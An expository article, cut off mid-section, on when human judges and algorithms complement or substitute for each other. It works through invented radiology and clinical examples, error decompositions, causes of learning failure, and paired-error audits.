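# Whether a human and an algorithm complement each other, and when a failure to learn only makes it look so

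## What it means for an algorithm to complement or replace a human judge

In many fields a trained person and a computer program now judge the same cases. Radiologists and image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "fracture" to pictures, assess the same X-rays, and loan officers and credit-scoring models assess the same applicants. Researchers who study human-algorithm complementarity ask whether such a pair decides better together than its better member does alone, or whether one could take over the other's work. A hospital that gets this wrong may keep paying for a second opinion that adds nothing, or may dismiss radiologists whose judgement it still needs.

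To compare a human with an algorithm, researchers need a reference standard, which is whatever a study counts as the correct answer, such as a biopsy result or the consensus of an expert panel. Each judge, human or machine, assesses the cases alone, and the researchers count how often each one matches the standard. They usually summarize the results as a single average, but they cannot tell from an average whether the two complement each other, because it combines the cases a judge does well on with those the same judge does badly on. They need an accuracy profile, which shows how accurate a judge is on each kind of case.

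### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of a hospital's scans show common findings and 20% show rare ones. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Algorithm | Radiologist | Common to algorithm, rare to radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Rare | 20% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| All cases | 100% | 88% | 85% | 93% |

The algorithm's average accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%, three points above the radiologist's. If the hospital had to pick one judge for every case, it should pick the algorithm. But the algorithm is better only on common findings, and the radiologist is better on rare ones. A pair whose accuracy profiles cross like this has a complement profile. The hospital can take advantage of it by routing, which means sending each case to one judge instead of combining two opinions. If common findings go to the algorithm and rare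 ones to the radiologist, accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93%. The five-point gain over the algorithm alone comes entirely from the rare findings, which are a fifth of the cases. The human and algorithm together are more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity.

Suppose the human is instead a trainee, who is right on 80% of the common findings and 55% of the rare ones. The same algorithm is at least as accurate as the trainee on each kind, so this pair has a substitute profile, and no way of dividing the two kinds of case between them is more accurate than sending every case to the algorithm. Whether the algorithm complements or replaces a human therefore depends on how accurate that human is on each kind of finding.

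Whether a human and an algorithm complement each other also depends on how finely one divides the cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides them into "regimes", within which each judge's expected loss is constant. (Loss is a penalty for error; the error rate is its simplest form.) There can be as many regimes as the data require, and a pair that look like substitutes on two broad kinds of case may each be better on some of twenty narrower ones. The model does not assume that anybody can tell which regime a case belongs to, and in practice telling them apart is a large part of the difficulty. The 93% above assumes that somebody recognises a rare finding before anybody has diagnosed it. If the sorting step caught half of the rare cases and mistook a third of the common ones for rare, the team would score about 87.8%, slightly below the algorithm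 alone.

### Three senses of "complement"

Writers on the subject use "complement" for at least three different things, and a pair of judges can satisfy one while failing another.

The commonest sense concerns the result of working together: the team beats its better member. With L for average loss, the condition is

L(team) < min( L(human), L(algorithm) ).

Donahue and colleagues take this definition from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call the same thing synergy. The test is demanding. In one of the clinical data sets they analyse, radiologists classifying knee lesions were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with help from a simulated algorithm, which was right 80% of the time by itself. The algorithm helped the radiologists slightly, but the team failed the test because it was less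 accurate than the algorithm alone.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the definition also has limitations. Nobody can check whether a human and an algorithm meet it until the correct answers are known, so it gives a clinician no guidance about a current patient. It is purely relative, so two poor judges meet it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. And a gain over the whole data set can hide a loss for one group of patients.

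In a different sense, two judges complement each other before they ever work together if their profiles cross, meaning that each has the lower loss in some cases. A crossing makes it possible for the team to do better than either judge alone but doesn't guarantee it. Donahue and colleagues give an example with two equally frequent regimes. The human's loss is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65, so the human loses 0.75 on average and the algorithm 0.5. If the final decision leans heavily on whichever judge is worse in each regime, the team's average loss is 0.79, higher than either judge's. If it favors the better judge three to one, the loss falls to 0.53, which is still worse than the algorithm alone. Picking the better judge in each regime would have brought it to 0.425. The same three-to-one weighting does succeed in another scenario, where the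 judges differ much more (1.15 for the human against 0.2 for the algorithm in one regime, 0.35 against 0.8 in the other). Their averages are again 0.75 and 0.5, and the team's loss is 0.45.

Real data show a similar shortfall. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) collected human and AI judgements on 3,957 items from eight data sets. Committees of unassisted humans were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the items, so perfect routing between them would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the AI alone. None of the routing and assistance methods tested captured this gain consistently. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a smaller potential gain, 8.9% of items, and a combined score of 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI's confidence was distributed in much the same way across its right and wrong answers,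 so it was no guide to which items a human should judge. Both studies count individual items, and those that only humans got right need not share a feature that anyone could recognise in advance.

Donahue and colleagues assume that in every regime the team's loss lies between the losses of its two members. If so, a team cannot beat an algorithm that is at least as good as the human in every regime, because the team can at best match the algorithm in each one. The assumption is reasonable for a person who picks one of two answers, but it can fail when the two opinions rest on different evidence about the same case.

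That possibility is the subject of the third sense, which comes from economics and concerns signals, meaning pieces of evidence such as a test result. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value v(S) of a signal S as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get from S by using it in the best possible way, compared with the best decision made without any signal. Let A be the algorithm's signal and H the human's. The two are complements when

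v(A, H) > v(A) + v(H).

Subtracting v(H) from both sides gives an equivalent condition, that the algorithm's signal is worth more to someone who already has the human's signal than to someone who has neither.

Amin and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the algorithm each flag 70% of sick patients and wrongly flag 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent given the patient's true condition. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because there are so many healthy patients that false alarms far outnumber true ones. Two flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is right only when disease is more likely than not, a single flag never changes the decision, so either signal alone has no value. The doctor treats nobody and misses all 1,000 sick patients in every million. With both signals, the doctor treats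 patients who have two flags, missing 510 of the sick and treating about 100 of the healthy, which is about 390 fewer errors per million patients.

In this example, the doctor and the algorithm are equally accurate on sick patients and equally accurate on healthy ones. Assigning sick patients to one and healthy patients to the other would therefore gain nothing, yet the two together perform better than either alone.

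In the 80/20 example, by contrast, the two signals are substitutes in the economic sense, although their profiles cross and routing gains five points. If a guess made without looking at the scan would be right half the time, the algorithm's signal alone adds 38 points of accuracy and the radiologist's alone adds 35. These sum to 73, but the two signals together can add at most 50, since accuracy stops at 100%. The same is true of any two judges who each remove more than half of the avoidable error alone, so for two competent judges the economic sense is a poor test of whether to keep both. The more useful quantity is what the human's signal adds to the algorithm's, v(A, H) − v(A). It can be positive when the signals are substitutes. It can also be positive when the human predicts worse than the algorithm, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) illustrates.

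Amin and colleagues apply the condition to one task at a time. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), whose work they draw on, use a stricter definition in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, where two signals are complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem. The two flags do not meet that standard. In a clinic where half of the patients had the disease, one flag would be worth 34.5 points of accuracy, but both together could be worth at most 50, which is less than twice as much. (The same happens if the disease stays rare but a missed case counts as 999 times worse than a needless treatment.) Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) explain the switch in *All Substitution Is Local* by proving that one signal can reduce the value of another only if it can move the decision-maker's belief past a point where the best action changes. One flag cannot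 do this when the disease is rare, but when the disease is common, one flag is often enough to decide whether to treat, so the other has less to contribute.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The comparison is older than machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' informal judgement with predictions from statistical formulas. In all of the about twenty studies that existed then, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. In a later preface to the book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a pooled analysis of 136 studies and reported that the evidence had continued overwhelmingly to support this finding.

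Meehl also described a case in which the human should overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, as he does most weeks. If an observer knows that the man broke his leg this morning, that fact alone is enough reason to ignore the prediction. Such knowledge is now called contextual information, meaning facts about a case that the human has and the algorithm is not given.

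Campagner and colleagues express both of Meehl's ideas as conditions on probabilities. Their "Meehl's postulate" holds when the algorithm is right more often than the human among sick patients and also among healthy ones. The broken-leg condition requires only that each group includes some patients whom the human gets right and the algorithm gets wrong. A human and an algorithm can meet both conditions at once. The pair then has a substitute profile when patients are divided into sick and healthy, but the human still gives the better answer for some of them.

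Whether the team benefits depends on how well the human can tell real exceptions to the algorithm's rule from imagined ones. Suppose the algorithm is more accurate overall than the human, and the team always keeps an answer on which both agree. Campagner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, such a team beats the algorithm if and only if it is right more often than wrong when it sides with the human against the algorithm. In four of their seven clinical data sets, clinicians who kept their own answer over the algorithm's were wrong more often than right, and in all four the team did worse than the algorithm alone.

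### Explanations of the difference

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) divides a decision into input, processing and output to explain why a human and an algorithm may be good at different things. If their inputs differ, there is an information asymmetry. A classifier gets the pixels of an X-ray, while the radiologist may also have talked to the patient or read the medical record. The machine can also have information the human lacks, such as laser measurements that a driving assistance system uses but the driver cannot see. If the inputs are the same but the processing differs, there is a capability asymmetry. For instance, people can often manage a task after a few trials, while models need large amounts of data but can pick up very small variations.

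Hemmer and colleagues tested each asymmetry in an experiment. In one, people estimated house prices with suggestions from a model trained on tabular data. They also had a photograph of the house, but the model did not. In the other, people classified images with help from models whose abilities differed from theirs to varying degrees. Both asymmetries increased the team's potential gain from choosing the better answer on each case, as well as its actual gain, and teams outperformed either the person or the model alone.

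The same authors use 25 imaginary cases to show the limit of choosing the better answer. The algorithm gets 13 of them wrong and the human 15, and both are wrong on 5. Always picking whichever judge is right would remove 8 of the algorithm's 13 errors. The other 5 can be corrected only if the two opinions together lead to an answer that neither judge gave. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour might see which region of the scan led to the algorithm's answer of "no cancer", and conclude that the tumour is benign.

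Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, divide the possible differences more finely, into four groups, including input, internal processing and output. Input includes the facts available about the case and past experience, since a model learns from many records of one narrow task and a person from a lifetime of varied ones. Internal processing includes causal beliefs about the world, perception, and the way each judge searches for a good rule. Output includes consistency, speed and the actions open to each. For example, a person screening reports of child maltreatment can telephone for more facts, while a model may only be able to recommend whether to investigate.

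Their remaining group, task definition, covers cases where the human and the model may be pursuing different goals or measuring different things. One hospital tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need, which contributed to worse care decisions for Black patients than for white ones. If accuracy had been measured against cost, the tool would have scored well and clinicians who were judging need would have scored worse, so a crossing can come from the choice of reference standard.

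The source of the difference also affects how a team should use it. Rastogi and colleagues distinguish complementarity across cases, where each case goes to one judge, from complementarity within a case, where both judges contribute to the same answer. They measure complementarity across cases by how much the human's weight in the decision varies from case to case. In the 80/20 example, that weight is 1 on a fifth of the cases and 0 on the rest, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the hospital blended the two opinions with the same weights on every scan, the variance would be zero and all the complementarity would be within cases. They also simulated two judges predicting an outcome from ten features. When the judges had no features in common, the best combination mostly blended their predictions. As the judges shared more features, the best combination moved towards relying on a single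 judge for each case.

Ferrario and colleagues object that the two-asymmetry account is very general and explains little about how a team compares and reconciles its inputs to reach a decision. The account also poses a problem for anyone deciding whether to keep both judges, because "capability" covers both differences that will last and differences that may not. Hemmer and colleagues include among these differences the fact that a model's experience is limited to the cases in its training data. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) gives a similar mixture of reasons why people may do better, including limited data, limited model capacity, superior human perception and evidence that only people have. More training data could remove the first of these reasons but not the last.

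The algorithm's 60% accuracy on rare findings has two possible explanations. The scan may lack information that the radiologist knows from the patient's history. Or the training set may have held too few rare scans for the algorithm to learn the right rule for them. That would be a learning failure, meaning that the algorithm does worse than the information it has would allow. The accuracy figures would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone why the profiles cross.

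## How a failure to learn can look like a division of expertise

Suppose a radiologist and an algorithm both see only a patient's X-ray, and both have learned the best possible rule for reading it. That rule, which statisticians call the Bayes predictor, gives each image the probability of disease among all patients with an image like it. The radiologist and the algorithm therefore arrive at the same probability for every patient. If they also use the same probability threshold for calling a scan abnormal, they always give the same answer, and the hospital gains nothing by using both.

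Now suppose that the training data contained too few scans of rare findings for the algorithm to learn the rule for them. The radiologist did learn it, and is more accurate on those scans. On common findings, the algorithm follows the best rule, while the radiologist has never quite learned to tell a harmless shadow from an early fracture, so their accuracy profiles cross. To the hospital, the algorithm seems good at routine work and the radiologist at unusual cases, although neither has any information about a patient that the other lacks. The profiles cross only because both failed to learn part of the best rule. If the radiologist followed it on every scan, they would be at least as accurate as the algorithm everywhere and could replace it.

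With enough images, an algorithm could in principle learn what the radiologist has learned from years of reading them, so that experience doesn't count as special knowledge. Knowing that a patient fell down the stairs last week does count, because an algorithm can't learn this from any number of other people's X-rays.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, say that a person can beat the best rule for a model's features only by having further features. That is true of the best rule, but an actual model may fall well short of it. A person can then beat the model with the same features or even fewer.

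Results from tasks in which both judges read the same written question suggest that such crossings do occur. Xu and colleagues examined the items on which people and an AI disagreed and found that errors clustered by type of item in some data sets. In one, the number of reasoning steps a question required could have been used to decide whether to send it to a person or the AI. In another, the AI was better at detecting technical threats and people were better at detecting social manipulation. Private information about the case is unlikely to explain much of this, since the case consists of the written question.

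The proviso about cutoffs matters too, because two judges can differ only in their cutoffs. A doctor who flags anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease catches more of the sick, and wrongly flags more of the healthy, than a doctor who flags only those with at least a 50% chance. If researchers divide the patients into sick and healthy, the two profiles cross, even though the doctors don't differ in information or learning. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) studied doctors in China who assessed couples before pregnancy for the risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, some flagged almost everybody and others almost nobody. Their false positive rates averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

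Feng and colleagues also show how such a group can look worse than an algorithm even when none of its members is worse. As the cutoff for flagging patients varies, the best rule traces a curve of the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged. This curve bends downwards, so if the doctors are all on it but use different cutoffs, their average falls below it. Comparing the doctors' underlying probability estimates, instead of their yes-or-no answers, removes the effect of the cutoff.

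### Splitting the gap between the two judges

Let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The algorithm gets the image, X, and reports a probability f that the patient has the disease. The radiologist sees the image and has contextual information U, such as the patient's history, and reports a probability g. Let m be the best prediction from X alone, which is the average of Y among patients with the same X, and let q be the best prediction from X and U together.

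The algorithm's miss on a patient splits into two parts:

Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f).

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross product, 2(Y − m)(m − f). Among patients with the same image, m − f is the same for everyone and Y − m averages zero, so the cross product averages zero. With E for the average over all patients,

E(Y − f)² = E(Y − m)² + E(f − m)².

The same steps for the radiologist, with q in place of m, give

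E(Y − g)² = E(Y − q)² + E(g − q)².

Subtracting one from the other,

algorithm's error − radiologist's error = [E(Y − m)² − E(Y − q)²] + E(f − m)² − E(g − q)².

The bracket is the value of the contextual information. E(Y − m)² is the variance in the outcome that remains once someone knows the image, and E(Y − q)² is the variance that remains once they also know the history. The difference can't be negative, because anyone can ignore the history. It equals E(q − m)², so it is large when the history often changes the best prediction by a lot, and zero when the history never changes it.

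E(f − m)² is the algorithm's excess error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the best ones that the image allows. This term measures what the algorithm failed to learn, and better training can shrink it to zero.

E(g − q)² is the radiologist's excess error, the distance from the best use of image and history together. It has a minus sign because it reduces the radiologist's lead. It also includes error that doesn't come from a failure to learn. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk prediction in the criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the human's prediction as a function of X, U and noise, where noise includes a judge's fatigue and a defendant's demeanour. If this noise has no bearing on the outcome, it adds to the human's excess error.

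Amin and colleagues supply both pieces of this formula. Under squared error, they value a signal by how much it reduces the outcome's variance. They also prove, for squared error and a family of related losses, that a person's gain from an AI's advice equals the advice's value to someone with that person's knowledge, minus the person's distance from the best use of it. Applying the same step to each judge separately and subtracting gives the comparison above.

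It is hard to infer the cause of the errors from the errors alone. Suppose half the patients in a group have the disease, and an algorithm gives every patient in the group a probability of 0.5.

| Situation | Algorithm's error | Radiologist's error | Value of history | Algorithm's excess error | Radiologist's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History separates patients at 80% risk from those at 20%, and the image doesn't | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
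| A sign in the image separates them, but the algorithm hasn't learned it | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| History separates patients at 70% risk from those at 30%, and the radiologist treats both groups as certain | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |

A radiologist may distinguish patients better than an algorithm by using their history, which isn't in the image, or by using a sign in the image that the algorithm hasn't learned. The errors are identical in both cases, but more training would remove the radiologist's lead only in the second. An overconfident radiologist can predict worse than the algorithm and still have useful information, which a hospital would lose if it dismissed the radiologist for poor accuracy.

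The formula also holds within any one kind of scan, which leads to a slightly surprising result. Where the algorithm is the more accurate judge, the left-hand side is negative. The value of the history and the algorithm's excess error can't be negative, so the radiologist's excess error must be positive. Whenever the human sees everything that the algorithm gets, then, the algorithm's lead on any kind of case comes from the human's failure to make full use of the evidence. Only the human's lead has an ambiguous cause. (If the algorithm has information of its own, such as a sensor reading that the human never sees, the value of that information also counts in its favour.)

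Hemmer and colleagues' capability asymmetry corresponds to the two excess errors, and their information asymmetry to the value of what only one judge has.

### The hospital retrains its algorithm

In the 80/20 example, the radiologist was right on 85% of both common and rare findings, and sending the rare ones to the radiologist raised accuracy by five points. Suppose the hospital now collects many more scans of rare findings and retrains the algorithm, and its accuracy on common findings stays at 95%.

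| | Algorithm, rare findings | Algorithm, all cases | Best division of the cases | Gain from routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 60% | 88% | 93% | 5 points |
| After retraining, if the algorithm lacked examples | 90% | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| After retraining, if the deciding fact isn't in the image | 62% | 88.4% | 93% | 4.6 points |

If the algorithm lacked examples, retraining raises its overall accuracy to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94%. It is now better than the radiologist on both kinds of finding, so the complement profile has become a substitute profile. Sending the rare findings to the radiologist would lower accuracy to 93%. If instead the deciding fact is in the patient's history, the extra scans raise accuracy on rare findings by only two points, and sending those findings to the radiologist helps nearly as much as before.

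Most real cases will probably fall somewhere in between. As long as the algorithm's accuracy on rare findings, a, is below the radiologist's 85%, the gain from routing is 0.2 × (85 − a) points, so it shrinks by one point for every five points the algorithm improves on those findings.

The same calculation can be done in points of accuracy, where a judge's excess error is the number of points it falls short of the best rule for its information. Before retraining, the radiologist led by 25 points on rare findings. If 90% is the most that anyone could achieve from the image, the algorithm was 30 points short. Since the radiologist led by only 25, the radiologist must also have been at least five points short of the best rule for the radiologist's information. If the most that anyone could achieve from the image is 62%, the algorithm's failure to learn explains only two of the 25 points, and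 the history must be worth at least 23 points.

Both conclusions depend on knowing the highest achievable accuracy, and a single retraining run gives only a lower bound on it. An algorithm that stops at 62% may still be using the wrong method. The retrained algorithm still gets one in ten rare findings wrong, and the radiologist may know something that would correct some of those errors if the two combined their opinions, even though routing cases between them no longer improves accuracy.

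### How algorithms fail to learn

A shortage of examples mostly affects rare conditions and groups who seldom appear in the records. It is the easiest cause to understand and, if the cases exist, usually the easiest to fix.

A model may also be too simple for the pattern. Suppose that a disease is present when a scan shows exactly one of two signs and absent when it shows both or neither, with all four combinations equally common. A score that adds up points for each sign has no correlation with the disease, however many scans the algorithm trains on. A radiologist who knows the rule can use the same two signs to make the right diagnosis every time. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) write in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that an expert whose judgement improves on every model in a given class may have information that the models lack, may be using a rule that no model in the class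 can express, or both.

Simple models are common in practice. Most risk tools in criminal justice rely on older statistical methods, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, appears to take its weights from a logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. But a simple model fails to learn only if the data contain a pattern it can't express. The evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed, possibly because the risk tools work from a few plain facts such as age and criminal history.

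Wrong labels cause a different problem, because an algorithm can learn them well. If the doctors who labelled the training scans regularly missed early fractures, the algorithm learns to call early fractures normal. Training it on more scans labelled by the same doctors will make it repeat this mistake more consistently.

The last cause, which is harder to notice, is that some outcomes are missing because of what people decided earlier. A hospital often finds out whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test, and a court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend only if a judge releases them. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with showing in 2017 how this "selective labels" problem complicates the study of judges' decisions.

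*Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) describes a simple version. A decision-maker uses an initial set of cases with known outcomes to set a cutoff on a score. The decision-maker then admits new applicants who score at or above the cutoff and observes outcomes only for them. New training data therefore come only from above the cutoff. The estimates below it don't improve because they still rely on the initial cases, and the data as a whole no longer represent the people who apply.

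The damage is greater when doctors use facts that the algorithm doesn't get to decide whom to test. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans with the same faint mark (the figures are again invented). Of the 200 with a family history of the disease, 30% have the disease, as do 5% of the other 800. That is 60 + 40 = 100 sick patients, or 10% of the total. The doctors test only those with a family history, so the records contain 60 sick patients out of 200. An algorithm that gets only the image learns that the mark means a 30% risk, three times the true figure. Even a hundred times as many records collected the same way wouldn't correct the error.

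The algorithm's excess error on these patients is (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.04. Knowing the family history reduces error by another 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.01. A doctor who judges both groups correctly therefore has an error 0.05 lower than the algorithm's, and four-fifths of that gap comes from how the hospital collected its outcomes. Testing a large random sample of patients with the mark and retraining the algorithm on the results would remove that four-fifths, but the rest would last as long as the algorithm lacked the family history.

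Alur and colleagues set problems of this kind aside in their study of X-ray diagnosis, on the grounds that a physician's diagnosis doesn't change whether the patient has the disease at the time. That is true, but the diagnosis can still determine whether anyone checks for the disease.

### How people fail to learn

People learn from far fewer cases than algorithms do. Feng and colleagues trained their algorithm on around 150,000 checkups, whereas the median doctor in their comparison data had made about 400 diagnoses. A complication that affects one pregnancy in 1,000 would appear about 150 times in the algorithm's training data, but a doctor who saw 400 patients would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing a case.

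*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models a doctor who learns from experience while working with an algorithm that has estimated the same relationships from much more data. In this model, if the doctor hasn't yet learned to interpret the most informative fact about a patient, showing a less informative fact that the doctor and the algorithm interpret the same way may lead to a better decision.

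People also learn little from experience without feedback. The Chinese doctors typically didn't find out how earlier pregnancies had ended before they assessed later patients, so Feng and colleagues assume that no doctor improved during the study. Their algorithm, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), outperformed 46.1% of the doctors by the study's statistical criterion. It outperformed 51.2% of those who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. Poorer training or narrower experience in the clinics may explain the difference, but we can't tell from these figures whether a doctor never learned the rule or had less information.

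Someone who supervises an algorithm also has to learn how good it is, and failing to do so can produce behaviour that looks like a partnership. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who decides whether to perform biopsies, with advice from a machine that is either better or worse than the doctor. The better of the two should prevail whenever they disagree, so there is no division of expertise between them. But only a biopsy reveals whether the machine was right, so the doctor revises their opinion of the machine only after performing one.

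To put invented numbers into their formulas, suppose that 20% of patients have the disease and that a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is at least 20%. The doctor catches 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. The machine is better than the doctor, catching 90% of sick patients and wrongly flagging 10% of healthy ones. A worse machine would catch 70% and wrongly flag 30%.

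Once the doctor trusts the machine enough to follow it, 26 of every 100 patients have a biopsy, 18 of them sick and 8 healthy. Each sick patient found multiplies the odds that this is the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. Together the 26 results cut the odds by a factor of about 70, although the machine is performing exactly as the better kind should. The doctor gives it no credit for the 72 healthy patients it correctly cleared, who would have more than made up for the false alarms.

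So the doctor loses faith and goes back to their own judgement. They then biopsy some patients the machine had cleared, find that it was usually right, and start to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the disease is rarer than a certain threshold, about 33% with these numbers, the doctor's opinion swings back and forth forever. The doctor never ignores the machine entirely but regularly overrules it. If the machine is the worse kind and the disease is common enough, the doctor may instead become permanently convinced that it is the better kind. In an extension where the machine does complement the doctor, the doctor may end up requiring both to flag a patient when a flag from either should be enough.

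The swings stop if the doctor also learns from patients who had no biopsy, by considering how the machine's opinions compared with the doctor's own. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary of the work for general readers, points out that people usually attribute such overruling to mistrust of machines. In the model, the overruling occurs without any mistrust.

De Véricourt and Gurkan present their findings as a new explanation for human-machine complementarity. Theirs seems to be the single publication that comes closest to claiming that a failure to learn can pass for a division of expertise. But their doctor fails to learn the quality of the machine, while the general argument is about failing to learn from the cases themselves, and it has to be assembled from several works. Amin and colleagues address the value of information and the loss from using it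 badly. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a person needs extra information to beat the best rule, and Alur and colleagues point out that a person may beat the available models without any.

### Whether the cause matters while the gain lasts

A hospital director might object that none of this matters to today's patients. If sending rare findings to the radiologist prevents five wrong answers in every hundred, it does so whether the algorithm lacks information or lacks training.

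The theory of combining judges supports the director. In Donahue and colleagues' model, whether a team can beat its better member does not depend on why the judges' losses vary between regimes. The team can succeed even if both judges do worse in the same regime. Alur and colleagues say they take no position on where an expert's advantage comes from. In their study of chest X-rays, nearly 30% of patients belonged to a group for whom physicians' judgement could improve on the algorithms' predictions, and a hospital could use that finding without knowing the reason for it.

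The objection is correct for today's cases, but the cause matters for decisions that take years to show results, such as how many radiologists to train or whether to pay for more scans. If the algorithm lacks examples, the five-point gain lasts until somebody supplies them, which may be as soon as the next version of the software. A hospital that had reorganised a department around the radiologist's skill with rare findings would then have done so for nothing. If the deciding fact is in the patient's history, paying for extra scans raises overall accuracy by 0.4 points. The hospital would do better to keep the radiologist on those cases, or to record the history in a form the algorithm can use. Training or prompt feedback might also reduce the radiologist's ten-point deficit on common findings.

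Amin and colleagues model knowledge as a stock of many small cues, which helps in thinking about how long a human advantage will last. An AI can acquire some of these cues, but others, such as certain physical observations made on the spot, are out of its reach. Suppose there are 100 equally informative cues, 80 of them within the AI's reach, and the human knows 50, including 40 of those 80. If the AI has learned a random 40 of the 80, it shares about 20 with the human and lacks about 30 that the human knows. Once a later model has learned all 80, it lacks only 10 of the human's cues. About two-thirds of the original advantage therefore came from cues that the AI could have learned but hadn't. The human knows about half of the AI's cues at both stages, so this overlap can't be used to predict that the advantage will shrink.

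New sensors or new kinds of records could eventually give the AI access to the last ten cues. Their value also depends on how the human uses them. People may treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though it rests partly on information they have already seen, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues show that if people keep making this mistake as AI improves, an AI working alone eventually outperforms a person who uses it, because counting the shared evidence twice reduces accuracy by more than the person's own cues improve it.

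Routing cases to the better judge is also harder when the human's advantage comes from private information. If an algorithm has failed to learn some kind of image, a routing system can recognize those images and send them to the radiologist. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a routing system must be able to identify the cases on which each judge is better, and conclude that it will probably fall short when the human relies on facts it can't observe. For example, a scan may look routine to the system, but a radiologist who knew that the patient fell last week would have looked at it again.

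## Recording where each one errs and working out the possible gain

To find out whether its radiologist and its algorithm err on the same patients, a hospital has to record both answers for every case, because their average accuracies don't show this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a procedure for this, called a paired-error audit, to be done before adopting a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can suggest a diagnosis from a written case.

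The clinician first writes down a diagnosis and a plan. The evaluators then give the same information to a fixed version of the model and score both answers against a reference standard that they chose in advance. Each case goes into one of four cells: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. Neither the clinician nor the model may see the other's answer, because one could copy the other. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

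To their knowledge, nobody has published such a table for unaided clinicians and a fixed LLM on a hospital's own cases. They illustrate the audit with invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| All | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician's error rate is 8.0 + 1.5 = 9.5%, and the model's is 6.0 + 1.5 = 7.5%. The 15 cases that both get wrong are shared errors, also called double faults.

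Now suppose that somebody always knew which of the two was right and followed that judge. Only the shared errors would remain, so accuracy would be 98.5%. The model alone scores 92.5%, so the possible gain is 6 points, which is the share of cases that only the model gets wrong. In any table, the possible gain is the share of cases that only the better judge gets wrong, because a perfect choice between the two answers removes those errors and leaves the shared ones. Both judges make the shared errors, so the better judge always has the smaller one-sided cell, and the possible gain is the smaller of the two.

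The other cell, the 8% of cases in which the model would correct the clinician, is the possible gain over the clinician alone. A hospital that could also use the model alone should compare the pair with the model, which makes the possible gain 6%. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, only the human committees were wrong on 15.5% of the items and only the AI was wrong on 12.7%, so the possible gain is the smaller share, 12.7%.

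### Measuring how far the errors overlap

If the clinician and the model erred independently, they would both be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. The audit found 15, which is 2.1 times as many. With e for each judge's error rate and s for the share of shared errors, the correlation between their errors is

(s − e₁e₂) / √( e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂) ) = (0.015 − 0.0071) / 0.0772 ≈ 0.10.

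A correlation of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means that the two judges err on exactly the same cases.

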